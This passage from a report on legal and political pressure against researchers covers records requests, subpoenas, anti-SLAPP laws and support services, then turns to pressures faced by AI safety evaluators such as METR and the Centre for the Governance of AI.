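Cuccinelli complained that state agencies would no longer have to show state property to fraud investigators, the Augusta Free Press reported. He had a point, because the majority's reasoning would have protected the university even if his evidence had been good. The court did not address academic freedom or whether his suspicions were justified. A private university is an ordinary corporation, and a researcher is a "natural person", so the ruling protects neither from a demand under the same Act. Virginia's legislature could also extend the Act to public universities.

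### The American Tradition Institute's request

While that case was still in the courts, the American Tradition Institute and a state legislator, Robert Marshall, used Virginia's records law to ask for many of the same papers. On 6 January 2011 they requested every document Mann had produced or received while working for the university. Justice Lemons describes what followed in *American Tradition Institute v. Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia* (2014).

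The university found 34,062 documents on a server and picked out about 8,000 that might fall within the request. It estimated the cost at $8,500 and took a deposit of $2,000, which ran out after staff had reviewed about 1,000 documents. The institute paid more, but went to court when the first documents did not arrive on time. In May 2011 a judge ordered the university to release 1,793 emails within 90 days. His order also let the institute's lawyers read the emails the university wanted to withhold, but only for use in the lawsuit.

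Mann joined the case that autumn because he did not think the university could fully protect his privacy and academic freedom. To avoid arguing over thousands of emails one by one, the two sides chose 31 examples for the judge to read in private. He ruled that the university could withhold them all, and the institute appealed.

Virginia's law exempts unpublished research records "of a proprietary nature". The institute argued that this covered only information with commercial value, whose release would cost the university money. The university replied that "proprietary" meant that it owned and controlled the records. In April 2014 the state's Supreme Court sided with the university. The judges reasoned that the legislature wanted to keep public universities from falling behind private ones, which do not have to answer such requests. A public university could suffer if release damaged its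 research, made it harder to recruit staff or discouraged free discussion. John Simon, the university's provost, had told the court that scientists at private universities would stop working with public ones if a stranger could obtain every email about a draft.

This was a generous reading, since the same law tells judges to interpret exemptions narrowly. But a university must still show that the records come from research and are unpublished. Its financial and administrative records remain open, so the public can still find out who pays for a study. The exemption resembles Halpern's distinction between money and scientific discussion, and has the same weakness when somebody suspects misconduct.

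The court also let the university charge for the time it spent deciding which documents were exempt, which a British university cannot count towards the cost limit. Charging makes very broad requests expensive, but it also makes requests harder for a patient or a local newspaper to afford. Dimopoulos and colleagues suggest that Britain could make requesters pay more of the cost of large requests, limit their size and allow more attention to who is asking and why. The last change would help against a tobacco company that hides behind a law firm, but it would also give officials a new excuse to refuse their critics.

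The American Association of University Professors, which had supported Mann, notes in its summary of *American Tradition Institute v. Rector & Visitors of the University of Virginia* that the ruling was unanimous but applied only to a Virginia statute. Even in Virginia, the exemption belongs to the university, not the researcher, so the university may release the records if it chooses, and a researcher whose employer gives in has little to rely on.

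### The Arizona emails

In 2011 the American Tradition Institute, later renamed the Energy & Environment Legal Institute, also asked the University of Arizona for the emails of two climate scientists, Malcolm Hughes and Jonathan Overpeck. The university withheld about 1,700 of them, according to the Arizona Superior Court, and argued that it had weighed the state's interests against the public's right to see its records. The institute sued, and its lawyer said the lawsuit was meant to "put false science on trial", according to the AAUP. The dispute was about whether the emails were exempt, so his hostility did not decide the case.

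The courts changed direction several times:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Trial court | The university may withhold the emails |
| December 2015 | Court of Appeals | Partly overturned; the trial court must look again |
| 2016 | Trial court | The university must release the emails |
| September 2017 | Court of Appeals | Overturned; the trial court must look again |
| November 2017 | Trial court | The university must release the emails |
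| February 2018 | Trial court | No new trial; release within 90 days |
| August 2018 | Arizona Supreme Court | No further delay |

Arizona exempts unpublished research, drafts and plans for future studies from disclosure. The trial judge, James Marner, accepted that some of the emails might qualify. But the exemption ends when the subject matter of the records becomes available to the public, and he decided that this had happened, according to Howard Fischer's article *University of Arizona's emails about global warming conspiracy must see the light*. Virginia's exemption depends instead on whether the record itself has been published. The difference matters a great deal to climate scientists, who may have thousands of unpublished emails about a subject that is already public.

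The AAUP celebrated the 2017 appeal decision as a "Win for Climate Science", but it only sent the case back to the same judge. The Climate Litigation Database's *Energy & Environment Legal Institute v. Arizona Board of Regents* records that the state's highest court then refused to delay the release or take up the university's petition. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Energy & Environmental Legal Institute v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2015) states that the first appeal created no legal precedent. So after seven years, other researchers in Arizona still had little binding guidance on which emails they could keep private.

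### Subpoenas in lawsuits

A judge has more flexibility to protect a researcher from a subpoena in a lawsuit than an official has when applying an exemption, because the judge can narrow the subpoena to suit the case. Under the American federal rules, a court must cancel or change a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and may protect confidential research and the work of experts whom neither side has hired. If the party seeking this material has a substantial need for it, the court can order disclosure on conditions, including reasonable payment to the researcher.

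The leading case on unfinished research, *Dow Chemical v. Allen* (1982), arose from an EPA administrative hearing on whether to ban two of Dow's herbicides, 2,4,5-T and silvex. James Allen and a colleague at the University of Wisconsin were feeding monkeys small amounts of dioxin, a toxic contaminant of 2,4,5-T. Dow obtained subpoenas for all their notes, working papers and raw data from studies still under way.

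A federal appeals court refused to enforce the subpoenas after weighing Dow's need for the documents against the burden on the researchers and the threat to academic freedom. Dow's need was modest, because the studies were incomplete and EPA was not relying on them. The potential harm was greater, because the researchers would have had to spend time responding to Dow instead of finishing the studies, and they feared that early release would make the work impossible to publish. But the judges did not give scientists an absolute privilege, and accepted that another company's need might be strong enough to outweigh academic freedom.

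Courts may give research data less protection after publication. Tobacco companies facing lawsuits wanted the data behind Irving Selikoff's studies of asbestos, smoking and lung cancer. A New York state court quashed their subpoenas, but the companies tried again in federal court, where an appeals court in 1989 upheld a narrower order that let the researchers remove participants' identities. The companies had a much better reason than Dow to check the data, because the studies were finished and expert witnesses against the companies were likely to rely on them.

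*Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998) extended the protection to researchers' confidential sources. Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees of the browser maker Netscape for a book about its competition with Microsoft, and had promised to keep the interviews confidential. Microsoft subpoenaed their notes, tapes and transcripts while defending itself against a government antitrust case.

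The appeals court treated the two academics much like journalists. Microsoft first had to show that its claim to need the material was not frivolous, and the researchers then had to show that they had a real reason to keep it confidential. The court weighed these interests by considering how relevant the interviews were, whether Microsoft could get the information elsewhere, and how disclosure would affect future research. It let the researchers withhold the material because Microsoft knew who many of the interviewees were and could question them under oath, the researchers had no part in the antitrust case, and people would be less willing to talk to academics who could not keep a promise of confidentiality.

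However, courts may override a promise of confidentiality in a criminal investigation. Boston College had recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland and promised not to release them until the interviewees died. British police investigating a murder sought the recordings through the American government. In 2012 the same appeals court that had protected Cusumano decided that the need to investigate serious crime outweighed the researchers' promise. It later reduced the number of interviews the college had to hand over.

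Under these precedents, courts usually side with researchers if the study is unfinished, the order is broad, and the other side can get the information elsewhere. But judges may weigh the same factors differently, and someone has to pay a lawyer to argue them, as Fischer did in the Joe Camel case.

### Certificates of confidentiality

Health researchers in the United States can get firmer protection for their participants. A certificate of confidentiality forbids researchers to disclose names and other identifying information in a lawsuit, a criminal case or a legislative inquiry without the participant's consent. Since 2017 the National Institutes of Health has automatically issued certificates for research it funds that collects sensitive information about identifiable people. Researchers with other funding can apply for one.

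New York's highest court enforced an early version of this protection in 1973. A witness to a murder thought she had seen the killer at a methadone clinic, and prosecutors demanded photographs of its patients. Robert Newman, who ran the city's methadone programme, refused and was held in contempt. The court overturned the contempt order because federal law had authorised him to keep the patients' identities private.

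The protection has exceptions, such as when another law requires researchers to report an infectious disease. Certificates also do not cover anonymous data or a scientist's own correspondence. A certificate could have protected the children's names in Fischer's study, but not his drafts or the names of his funders.

### Congressional subpoenas

A researcher has fewer defences against Congress than against a company. A committee's subpoena must fall within the authority its chamber has given it, serve a legislative purpose and seek material relevant to the inquiry. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld an investigation of the Justice Department because it concerned a subject on which Congress could pass a law. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Court added that an inquiry need not lead to any particular result. A committee that asks about a study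 can usually say that it is considering changes to research funding, environmental law or the rules for expert advice. Congress may not investigate purely private matters or act as a prosecutor, but a study that has a federal grant or influences a regulation is hard to describe as purely private.

*Eastland* also means that recipients can seldom challenge a subpoena in advance. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, and the court held that this protection covers issuing a subpoena.

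The First Amendment offers some protection, but two cases from the 1950s show that it is uncertain. New Hampshire's attorney general, investigating for the state legislature, questioned the Marxist economist Paul Sweezy about a lecture he had given at the state university. Sweezy refused to answer and was convicted of contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1957. Two justices based their decision on academic freedom, while the main opinion relied on the lack of any clear sign that the legislature had wanted the answers. Two years later the court upheld the conviction of Lloyd Barenblatt, a former university teacher who had refused to tell a House committee whether he was a Communist. It decided by five votes to four that the government's interest in national security outweighed his rights. A committee with a clear mandate and a serious subject will therefore probably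 win against a researcher who refuses to answer.

Researchers also cannot count on the privileges that apply in court, because committees claim the right to decide whether to respect them. A promise to a colleague offers even less protection.

A contempt vote does not always lead to a prosecution, because the Justice Department decides in practice whether to bring charges. In its inquiry into the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, the House referred four of President Trump's former aides for contempt. Prosecutors charged Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, who each served four months in prison in 2024, but not Mark Meadows or Dan Scavino. Meadows had handed over thousands of messages before he stopped cooperating. A researcher's risk of prosecution therefore depends partly on how the researcher behaves and partly on who runs the Justice Department.

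The best protection is often political. A chair may not want to hold a contempt vote that could fail, and a House subpoena lapses when that Congress ends. Lamar Smith, for example, never held a contempt vote over the NOAA emails. But these limits do little to protect a researcher whose university would rather hand over emails than fight.

### Lawsuits against researchers

A company can also sue a researcher for defamation, sometimes more to burden the researcher than to win. Lawyers call such a case a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP. Most American states have laws against them. Under a typical law, the researcher can ask the court to dismiss the case early, and the company must show that it has a realistic chance of winning. The court usually pauses demands for documents while it decides, and a company that loses may have to pay the researcher's legal costs. Congress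 has not passed a federal law of this kind, and federal courts disagree on whether to apply the state laws.

Anti-SLAPP laws protect speech on public matters, including speech that attacks scientists. In 2012 Michael Mann sued two writers who had accused him of manipulating data and compared him to a convicted child abuser. The writers invoked the District of Columbia's anti-SLAPP law. An appeals court decided in 2016 that Mann had enough evidence to go to trial, and a jury found in his favour in 2024. The law worked as intended, since it should not stop a claim backed by real evidence, but the process was slow. A researcher sued by a company could have faced the same wait.

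Ordinary defamation law may help more when the dispute is about a scientific paper. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a company sued over an article that compared its drug for premature babies unfavourably with a rival's. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the article drew its conclusions from data that nobody claimed were invented. The judges thought other scientists were better placed than a jury to settle the disagreement. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 protects peer-reviewed articles in scientific and academic journals unless the author acted with malice, but it does not give the same protection to a talk or newspaper interview about the article. Britain's 2023 anti-SLAPP law would seldom help, because it covers only cases connected with economic crime.

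The European Union adopted a broader directive in April 2024. It lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded claims early, and the claimant has to show that the claim deserves to go ahead. A court can also make the claimant set money aside for the defendant's costs, and can order a claimant who has abused the process to pay those costs or a penalty. The directive is meant to protect academics, among others. But it covers only cases with a cross-border element, so it does not apply if a French company sues a French researcher in a French court over a purely French matter. It also excludes criminal cases, although defamation is a crime in several member states.

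Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the directive into national law. Malta did so in 2024, but most governments were much slower. In October 2025, *Defending and promoting academic freedom* (Balme, 2025), a report for France's university presidents, was still proposing a civil fine for abusive lawsuits. Delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. In a country without the new rules, a judge can interpret existing law in the light of the directive, but a researcher cannot rely on the directive alone to demand early dismissal.

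### The protections compared

| Tool | Main protection | Who is covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK information request | Section 22A, for unfinished research | Universities and other public bodies | Ends after the last planned report; excludes environmental information |
| UK information request | Exemptions for personal, confidential and commercial information | Study participants, partners and public bodies | Seldom prevents the release of properly anonymised data |
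| US federal information request | *Forsham* | Private grantees whose data no agency has obtained | Papers sent to an agency; data behind findings used in regulation |
| US state information request | State research exemptions | Public universities in some states | Terms vary, and the university may choose to release |
| Civil investigative demand | The 2012 Virginia ruling | Virginia's public universities, under its fraud law | Private universities and individual researchers |
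| Parliamentary question or legislator's letter | No duty on the researcher to reply | Researchers outside government | Accusations stay on the record, and a subpoena may follow a committee chair's letter |
| Subpoena in a US lawsuit | Limits on undue burden; the balancing tests in *Dow* and *Cusumano* | Any researcher, with more protection for unfinished or confidential work | Unpredictable, and needs a lawyer |
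| Any US demand for participants' identities | Certificate of confidentiality | Participants in health research that has one | Anonymous data and researchers' correspondence |
| Congressional subpoena | Legislative purpose and the First Amendment | Everyone, in principle | The recipient usually has to refuse first and risk prosecution |
| Defamation lawsuit | Anti-SLAPP laws; protection for scientific articles | People who speak on public matters, where such laws exist | No US federal law; the EU directive covers only cross-border civil cases |

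## What can a researcher and an employer do when a request or inquiry arrives?

When someone requests a researcher's records, the researcher should first make sure nothing gets deleted, then talk to the university's legal or records office before answering. Most published advice comes from American groups that defend researchers, so it treats requests mainly as a threat. The University of Michigan Protections for Faculty Working Group's *Freedom of Information Act Guidance for Faculty* (2026) is among the most detailed guides. Professors wrote it with help from outside lawyers, and it is not university policy.

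### The response, step by step

The duty to preserve covers every document within the request, including those the university may later withhold. The researcher should therefore also turn off any automatic deletion of old email.

At Michigan, the records office usually contacts the researcher, sometimes weeks after the request came in. It may press for a quick answer because state law gives the university five business days to respond. But that first response generally only states whether the university has the documents and what processing them will cost. The working group recommends that researchers acknowledge the message, then take time to look through their records and get advice. Researchers should keep any opinion of the requester out of their messages to the office, which may also become public.

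The researcher then needs to know which law applies, because exemptions differ widely between American states. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, suggests asking the institution's lawyers, its records office or an outside legal group.

It is just as important to know that the university's lawyer represents the university, as Pandya and Kamola (2024) warn in *Responding to Freedom of Information (FOI) Requests at Public Universities*, written for the American Association of University Professors. The lawyer may decide that handing over records is easier than defending a refusal in court.

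If a request is broad, the university should ask the requester to narrow it before anyone starts reading the documents. The requester can refuse, but asking shows good faith. The University of Stirling never asked Philip Morris to narrow its request, and the Scottish Information Commissioner criticised the university for that.

The researcher and the lawyer should review the documents together, because the lawyer knows how officials and courts apply the exemptions and the researcher can recognise an unpublished result in a long email.

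When the university releases the documents, it can add a short note on the study's dates, methods and funding. The note gives journalists something to check quotations against, though it will not stop anyone from quoting selectively, as R.J. Reynolds did with Joseph DiFranza's "smoking guns" letter. Kate Starbird, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington who has faced many requests, has published a web page about them.

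Everyone involved should also log the hours they spend on a request. The Climatic Research Unit had no such record, so nobody could settle whether answering the requests it received took 1,000 hours or far fewer. A log can support a claim that a request is too burdensome, and it helps a researcher ask for less teaching.

Most of these steps also apply to subpoenas and letters from legislators, but missing a deadline or giving a false answer can have more serious consequences in those cases, so a lawyer should check any reply.

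### Deleting or hiding records

In the United Kingdom, it is an offence to destroy or conceal a requested record to prevent its release. Most American states regulate when public employees may delete records and have penalties for breaking the rules, according to Pandya and Kamola. They add that moving work email to a private account does not help, because many state laws cover public records wherever they are kept. Courts can also punish people who destroy documents under subpoena.

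Concealing documents can do more damage than releasing them. When Phil Jones asked a colleague to delete emails, he gave his critics a stronger argument than any they could draw from the temperature data.

### A request for all email on one study

Suppose a toxicologist at a public university in Michigan has linked a cleaning solvent to kidney disease. A trade association asks for all the emails she sent or received about the study in a six-year period. A keyword search finds 9,000 emails, or about 18,000 pages.

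The Arizona case gives a rough idea of how long the sorting would take. Jonathan Overpeck spent six weeks of a sabbatical going through 90,000 pages of email, according to Eco-Business' *The desperate but effective attempts to silence climate scientists*. If he worked 40 hours a week, he got through 375 pages an hour, a pace that allows sorting but not close reading. The other times in this example are assumptions.

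The university asks the association to leave out newsletters, calendar notices and duplicates, and to start with the last three years. The association agrees, which leaves 3,000 emails, or 6,000 pages. The toxicologist marks 600 of them for closer review because they contain drafts, reviewers' comments or details of patients. She spends a minute on each, and the legal office spends two minutes.

| Step | Toxicologist's hours | University staff's hours |
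|---|---|---|
| Preserve the files | 1 | 1 |
| Meet the legal office and get outside advice | 3 | 2 |
| Choose keywords and extract the email | 2 | 4 |
| Narrow the request | 2 | 3 |
| Sort 6,000 pages | 16 | 0 |
| Review 600 emails for exemptions | 10 | 20 |
| Write a note on the study and check the release | 4 | 3 |
| Keep the log | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 39 | 34 |

If the association had refused to narrow its request, and the same share of emails had needed closer review, the work would have taken 165 hours instead of 73. Either total fits the estimate in Higher Ed Dive that a typical request might take dozens or hundreds of hours.

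### Where the researcher and the employer disagree

In this example the toxicologist loses about a week of research. The association's deposit for the processing goes to the university. Michigan does not reduce a researcher's other duties to make up for the time. Departments may choose to do so, but the University of Michigan Protections for Faculty Working Group reports that some people who asked for this after several information requests got nothing. In Arizona, Overpeck's colleague Malcolm Hughes spent a whole summer collecting emails and lost a research grant because he neglected his other work.

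The toxicologist and the university may also disagree about what to release. Suppose forty of the emails discuss her next study. Michigan law may protect her unpublished drafts until she has had a chance to publish them, but it is less clear whether it also protects emails about a planned study. The university has a financial reason to release them, since it may have to pay fines and the association's legal fees if it withholds too much. But she may lose her lead over other scientists if they are released.

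The researcher could hire her own lawyer, but the university's current policy is not to pay for one in a lawsuit over records. The working group says researchers should at least consult their own lawyer before signing a sworn statement. According to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *A Guide to Open Records Laws and Protections for Research Materials* (2020), university lawyers cannot always mount a full defence, so a scientist may have to choose between giving up documents that the law could protect and preparing a costly defence alone.

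Sometimes the researcher has more to hide than the university does. If her emails suggest that she invented data, the university has to investigate, and she cannot assume that its lawyer will keep what she says from her employer. The public is then better off if the university does not simply take her side.

### What to prepare beforehand

Researchers can avoid some requests by publishing what outsiders will reasonably want. A data-sharing plan, agreed before the study begins, should state which data and code the team will publish and when, and how outsiders can check confidential material. The consent forms need to match the plan, or the researchers may promise participants more confidentiality than they can provide. The Climatic Research Unit might have avoided its first formal request by publishing a list of its weather stations. But a data-sharing plan does little to prevent requests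 for emails.

Researchers should also disclose their funding, including money for travel and public talks. Monsanto's $25,000 would have looked less damaging if Kevin Folta had mentioned it himself.

Researchers should keep work and private messages in separate accounts. Michigan has asked researchers to search their own phones for texts about work. The working group advises them never to use a private phone or account for university business, and to refuse such a search if they have followed this advice. This may not be enough, because people suing over records in Michigan argue that a professor's private emails are public if they concern the professor's research topic.

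The group's most important and most debatable recommendation is that researchers routinely discard old files and emails after perhaps two or three years, unless a university policy requires them to keep the records. This routine must begin before any request arrives. It would greatly reduce the work of answering a request for ten years of email. But Pandya and Kamola point out that state law may also limit what public employees can delete, so researchers should check it first.

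Discarding files can also weaken the science. Critics may question a study many years after publication, and the University of East Anglia looked evasive when it could not find its old data agreements. A sensible schedule would keep data, code, study plans and agreements much longer than routine email. The group also recommends discussing some matters by phone or in person, which protects honest conversations but could equally hide a company's influence. Eco-Business reports that Scott Pruitt used little email as head of the EPA, partly because an earlier records request had exposed his close ties to the fossil fuel industry.

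The employer can also arrange support in advance. New Zealand's Science Media Centre (2025) recommends a single point of contact, so that a researcher under attack does not also have to organise the response. A Canadian policy brief by CSDI (2025), a research centre at the University of British Columbia, proposes a standing team from the different support offices. Both address online harassment, but a researcher facing a large records request needs much the same help.

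Pandya and Kamola want universities to state in writing how they handle requests and which records they will go to court to protect. They acknowledge that university lawyers may prefer not to commit in advance. The policy should also state who pays if the researcher needs a separate lawyer. Paul Fischer learned only after R.J. Reynolds had served its subpoena that his college would not help him.

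### Where researchers can get outside help

The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund deals most directly with records requests and subpoenas. It began by supporting Michael Mann against the American Tradition Institute, then started training other scientists and offering them individual legal consultations, according to Scientific American's *How to Cope When Activists Ask for Climate Scientists' Personal Emails*. Its website has *Open Records Guides* (2025) to the law in each state, and it recruits lawyers to advise scientists for free. Mann won his case in Virginia, but the university had fought it too, so it is hard to tell from the win how much difference the fund made.

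The Dutch SafeScience service (WetenschapVeilig) mainly handles threats and intimidation. Universities and research bodies launched it in November 2022 with a website and a 24-hour telephone line. The service forwards each report to the researcher's employer, which arranges support, according to NL Times' *Dutch universities open hotline for threatened scientists and academics* (2022). The aim is to provide that support within one working day, according to Times Higher Education's *Dutch helpline for harassed academics gets first reports* (2022). The service is quick to use, but because it relies on the employer to arrange support, it is of less help to a researcher whose dispute is with the employer.

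Ad Valvas, a university newspaper in Amsterdam, reported that a few dozen researchers had used SafeScience by December 2023 and that the universities considered these cases only the "tip of the iceberg". NWO's *Dozens of safety measures for academics* (2024) reports on a study by the consultancy Technopolis, which counted 45 one-off and 14 lasting safety measures for university staff since SafeScience's launch. Institutions took contact details offline, moved people to other workplaces and sometimes hired guards. Many researchers report threats directly to their universities, so the 59 measures cannot all be attributed to SafeScience. The study did not establish whether the measures worked, but SafeScience planned to identify effective ones over the following months.

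Germany's Scicomm-Support has run a hotline since mid-2023. Communications staff from universities and research institutes answer it every day from 7 am to 10 pm. They help callers decide whether and how to reply to an attack, and can bring in lawyers or psychological counsellors. The service is free and callers can remain anonymous (Wandt and Küter 2026, *Scicomm-Support*), so researchers can use it without involving their employer.

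*You are not alone* (Goddar, 2025) reports that the German service handled 89 cases between July 2023 and May 2025, about a third of them intensively and some for up to a year. That is a small number, given that 45 per cent of some 2,600 scientists in a representative survey in Germany had experienced hostility towards science. But the most common form was insults and hurtful criticism, so many of those scientists may not have needed a hotline. A Bundestag paper called for an evaluation of the service and better records of cases, which would help to show whether Germany needs a national contact point.

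The Researcher Support Consortium in the United States focuses on preparing institutions. The political scientists Rebekah Tromble and Kathleen Searles created it in 2024, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Researcher Support Consortium Launched to Fight Intimidation* (2024). Tromble, who had faced online attacks over her own research, interviewed dozens of professors and reported that almost all of them found feeling alone the hardest part. The consortium's toolkit recommends a form for reporting harassment and a standing support team that includes IT and communications staff. It also recommends that research funders contribute to legal defence funds, The GW Hatchet reports. Tromble told Tollefson (2024), in *Harassed?*, that universities have "the primary responsibility to act".

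The interviews are good evidence of what targeted researchers want, but they cannot show whether a support team shortens a campaign or keeps anyone in a field. Nobody seems to have compared researchers who had such help with similar researchers who did not. The case counts from the Netherlands and Germany show only that some people sought help. Some of the advice is reasonable even without a trial, since a narrower request means fewer emails to read. The benefits of hotlines and support teams are harder to judge. In *Antwoord op schriftelijke vragen van GroenLinks-PvdA en JA21*, the Dutch education minister, Moes (2025), promised that a 2023 study of self-censorship among academics and students would be repeated in 2028. Even if the new study finds that they feel freer to speak, it will be hard to tell whether SafeScience contributed.

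## What pressure have AI safety evaluators met so far?

AI safety evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and check whether developers' safeguards work. Their findings now reach heads of government. On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

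No evaluator is publicly known to have faced a campaign like those against tobacco or climate researchers. Members of Congress have written to government agencies about AI safety research, and OpenAI has subpoenaed some of its critics, but those were mostly advocacy groups. The sharpest challenge to an evaluator so far has been a public argument about who pays for METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models.

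### Letters from Congress

In December 2023 six senior members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research. The members complained that AI safety researchers often relied on each other's findings, did not revise their work after expert criticism and disagreed about basic definitions. They wanted NIST to hold the field to the same standards as other federally funded science, and asked for a briefing on its plans.

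News reports said that NIST intended to work with the research organisation RAND. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. NIST told reporters that it was considering a competitive process.

Much of the members' criticism was fair. Evaluators often publish online without peer review. They also keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train models on the answers, but this makes the results harder to check. The letter was ordinary oversight of an agency about to spend public money, and the members did not ask for any researcher's records in it.

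In November 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, held a conference in San Francisco with AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, on how to test AI models and how much risk to accept. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in a letter to the Attorney General dated 21 November that the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a government or an organisation abroad, to disclose it.

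Cruz pointed out that the Centre had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers, and that its leaders were based in Britain. He asked the Justice Department for three things by 12 December:

- documents showing when the Centre had registered, if it had
- all correspondence between the department and the Centre about registration since January 2023
- all communications with the Centre or "foreign counterparts" under the department's own AI initiative.

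Cruz was right that the Centre did some political work, and that the law's exemption for scholarship covers only people who do nothing else. But an organisation has to register only if it acts for a foreign principal, and he did not show that the British government directed the Centre's American work or paid for most of it. He had a better argument about the Centre's American branch, which he called a shell with a "virtual office", because a branch that lobbies for its foreign parent might have to register. His letter did not separate this argument from the one about the Centre itself. He also claimed that the Centre seemed to focus on left-wing social policy, on the thin evidence that it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI.

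The Senate Commerce Committee made the accusation public in a press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*. The Justice Department does not seem to have acted on it. In February 2025 a new Attorney General, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Cruz became chair of the committee in January 2025, which gave him more power to pursue the matter, but he doesn't appear to have used it against the Centre.

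Cruz's letter came closer to organised pressure than the other congressional letters. The Centre's research could lead to limits on AI companies, which Cruz wanted to prevent. But this was not a campaign, because he sent only one letter, to a government department, and the Centre did not have to produce anything.

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, who had led the House inquiry into misinformation researchers, demanded documents from sixteen technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some news reports called the demands subpoenas and others called them letters. Jordan wanted the companies' communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether it had pressed them to make AI products censor lawful speech. Elon Musk's xAI was not on the list.

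Jordan's question was legitimate, as it had been in the earlier inquiry. The inquiry could have affected evaluators indirectly, since the request might have covered a company's messages to the AI Safety Institute. But none of the sixteen companies was an independent evaluator, and the demands do not seem to have led to any finding about one.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it was trying to restructure in a way that would give investors a larger role. Musk, one of its founders, was suing to stop this. During the lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* noted in October 2025 that the company had subpoenaed more groups than people had realised.

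OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small group that had campaigned for a Californian law on AI safety. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time with a subpoena for him as well. OpenAI demanded his private messages with Californian legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin did not hand them over, and he accused OpenAI of using a lawsuit to intimidate people who supported the law.

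The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises, received a similar demand. OpenAI subpoenaed the group's communications with journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others about the company's restructuring. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him if it had simply asked. He also said the subpoena made insurers unwilling to cover the group.

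OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that several organisations had started to oppose the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working with Musk. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, publicly questioned the subpoenas.

The company had some reason to ask about Musk. Ten years earlier, he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another of the seven groups, and a court might want to know if he was behind an outside group's brief. But a list of donors and any messages with Musk or his lawyers would have answered that question. Calvin's conversations with legislators about a state law had much less to do with the lawsuit. No court seems to have ruled publicly on whether these demands were too broad.

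The subpoenas look like organised pressure because OpenAI had a financial stake in the restructuring and repeatedly used a legal procedure against small organisations that had to find lawyers. But most of the seven organisations ran campaigns and did not study hazards. The Future of Life Institute comes closest to an evaluator because it publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety, although testing models is not its main work. So these cases show how an AI company might use a subpoena against an evaluator, but not that one has done so.

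### Who pays for METR?

METR studies what AI models can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. He gave METR as an example.

Two days later Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, attacked the idea in a long post on X. Bass (2026) argued that METR could not judge Anthropic fairly because both depended on the same fortune. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had put his Anthropic shares into a foundation, Good Ventures. According to Bass, the foundation supports the organisations that fund METR, so METR would suffer if Anthropic failed. He added that the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI, and that this journalism increases demand for evaluators. He called for a congressional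 investigation.

The post had nearly five million views within days, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos compared some of the claims with other reports and with Good Ventures' tax filing, but did not verify them. Readers can check the claims more fully against METR's page on its funding, *About METR*.

| Claim | What the records show | Does it hold? |
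|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7 billion | He confirms that his shares are in a foundation; Forbes estimates the holding at up to 0.8 per cent of the company | Partly; $7.7 billion is the top of the range |
| The shares are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | The latest tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic | Unproven |
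| METR depends on this money | METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving as a funder, but its list is incomplete | Unproven |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | METR takes no money from AI companies, but uses their models for free | No |
| The same money pays for journalism about AI's dangers | Coefficient Giving has given the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism $3.7 million directly | Largely; the link to Anthropic's shares is indirect |
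| METR and Anthropic belong to one community | METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees | Yes |

The $7.7 billion figure is 0.8 per cent of $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. If the $10.1 billion in the tax filing included the shares at about $500 million, an earlier Forbes estimate, Good Ventures had about $9.6 billion in other assets. That is more than the highest estimate of the stake, so the shares would make up less than half of its total assets. But the filing does not show whether Good Ventures holds the shares at all, and its other investments may have changed since.

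The claim about dependence matters most and is the hardest to settle. METR lists a wide range of supporters, including the Audacious Project (a fund connected to TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AISI. It also has a contract with the European AI Office. But the list ends with "many others" and gives no amounts. It includes pooled funds, which combine gifts from several donors, so a donor's money can reach METR without the donor being named.

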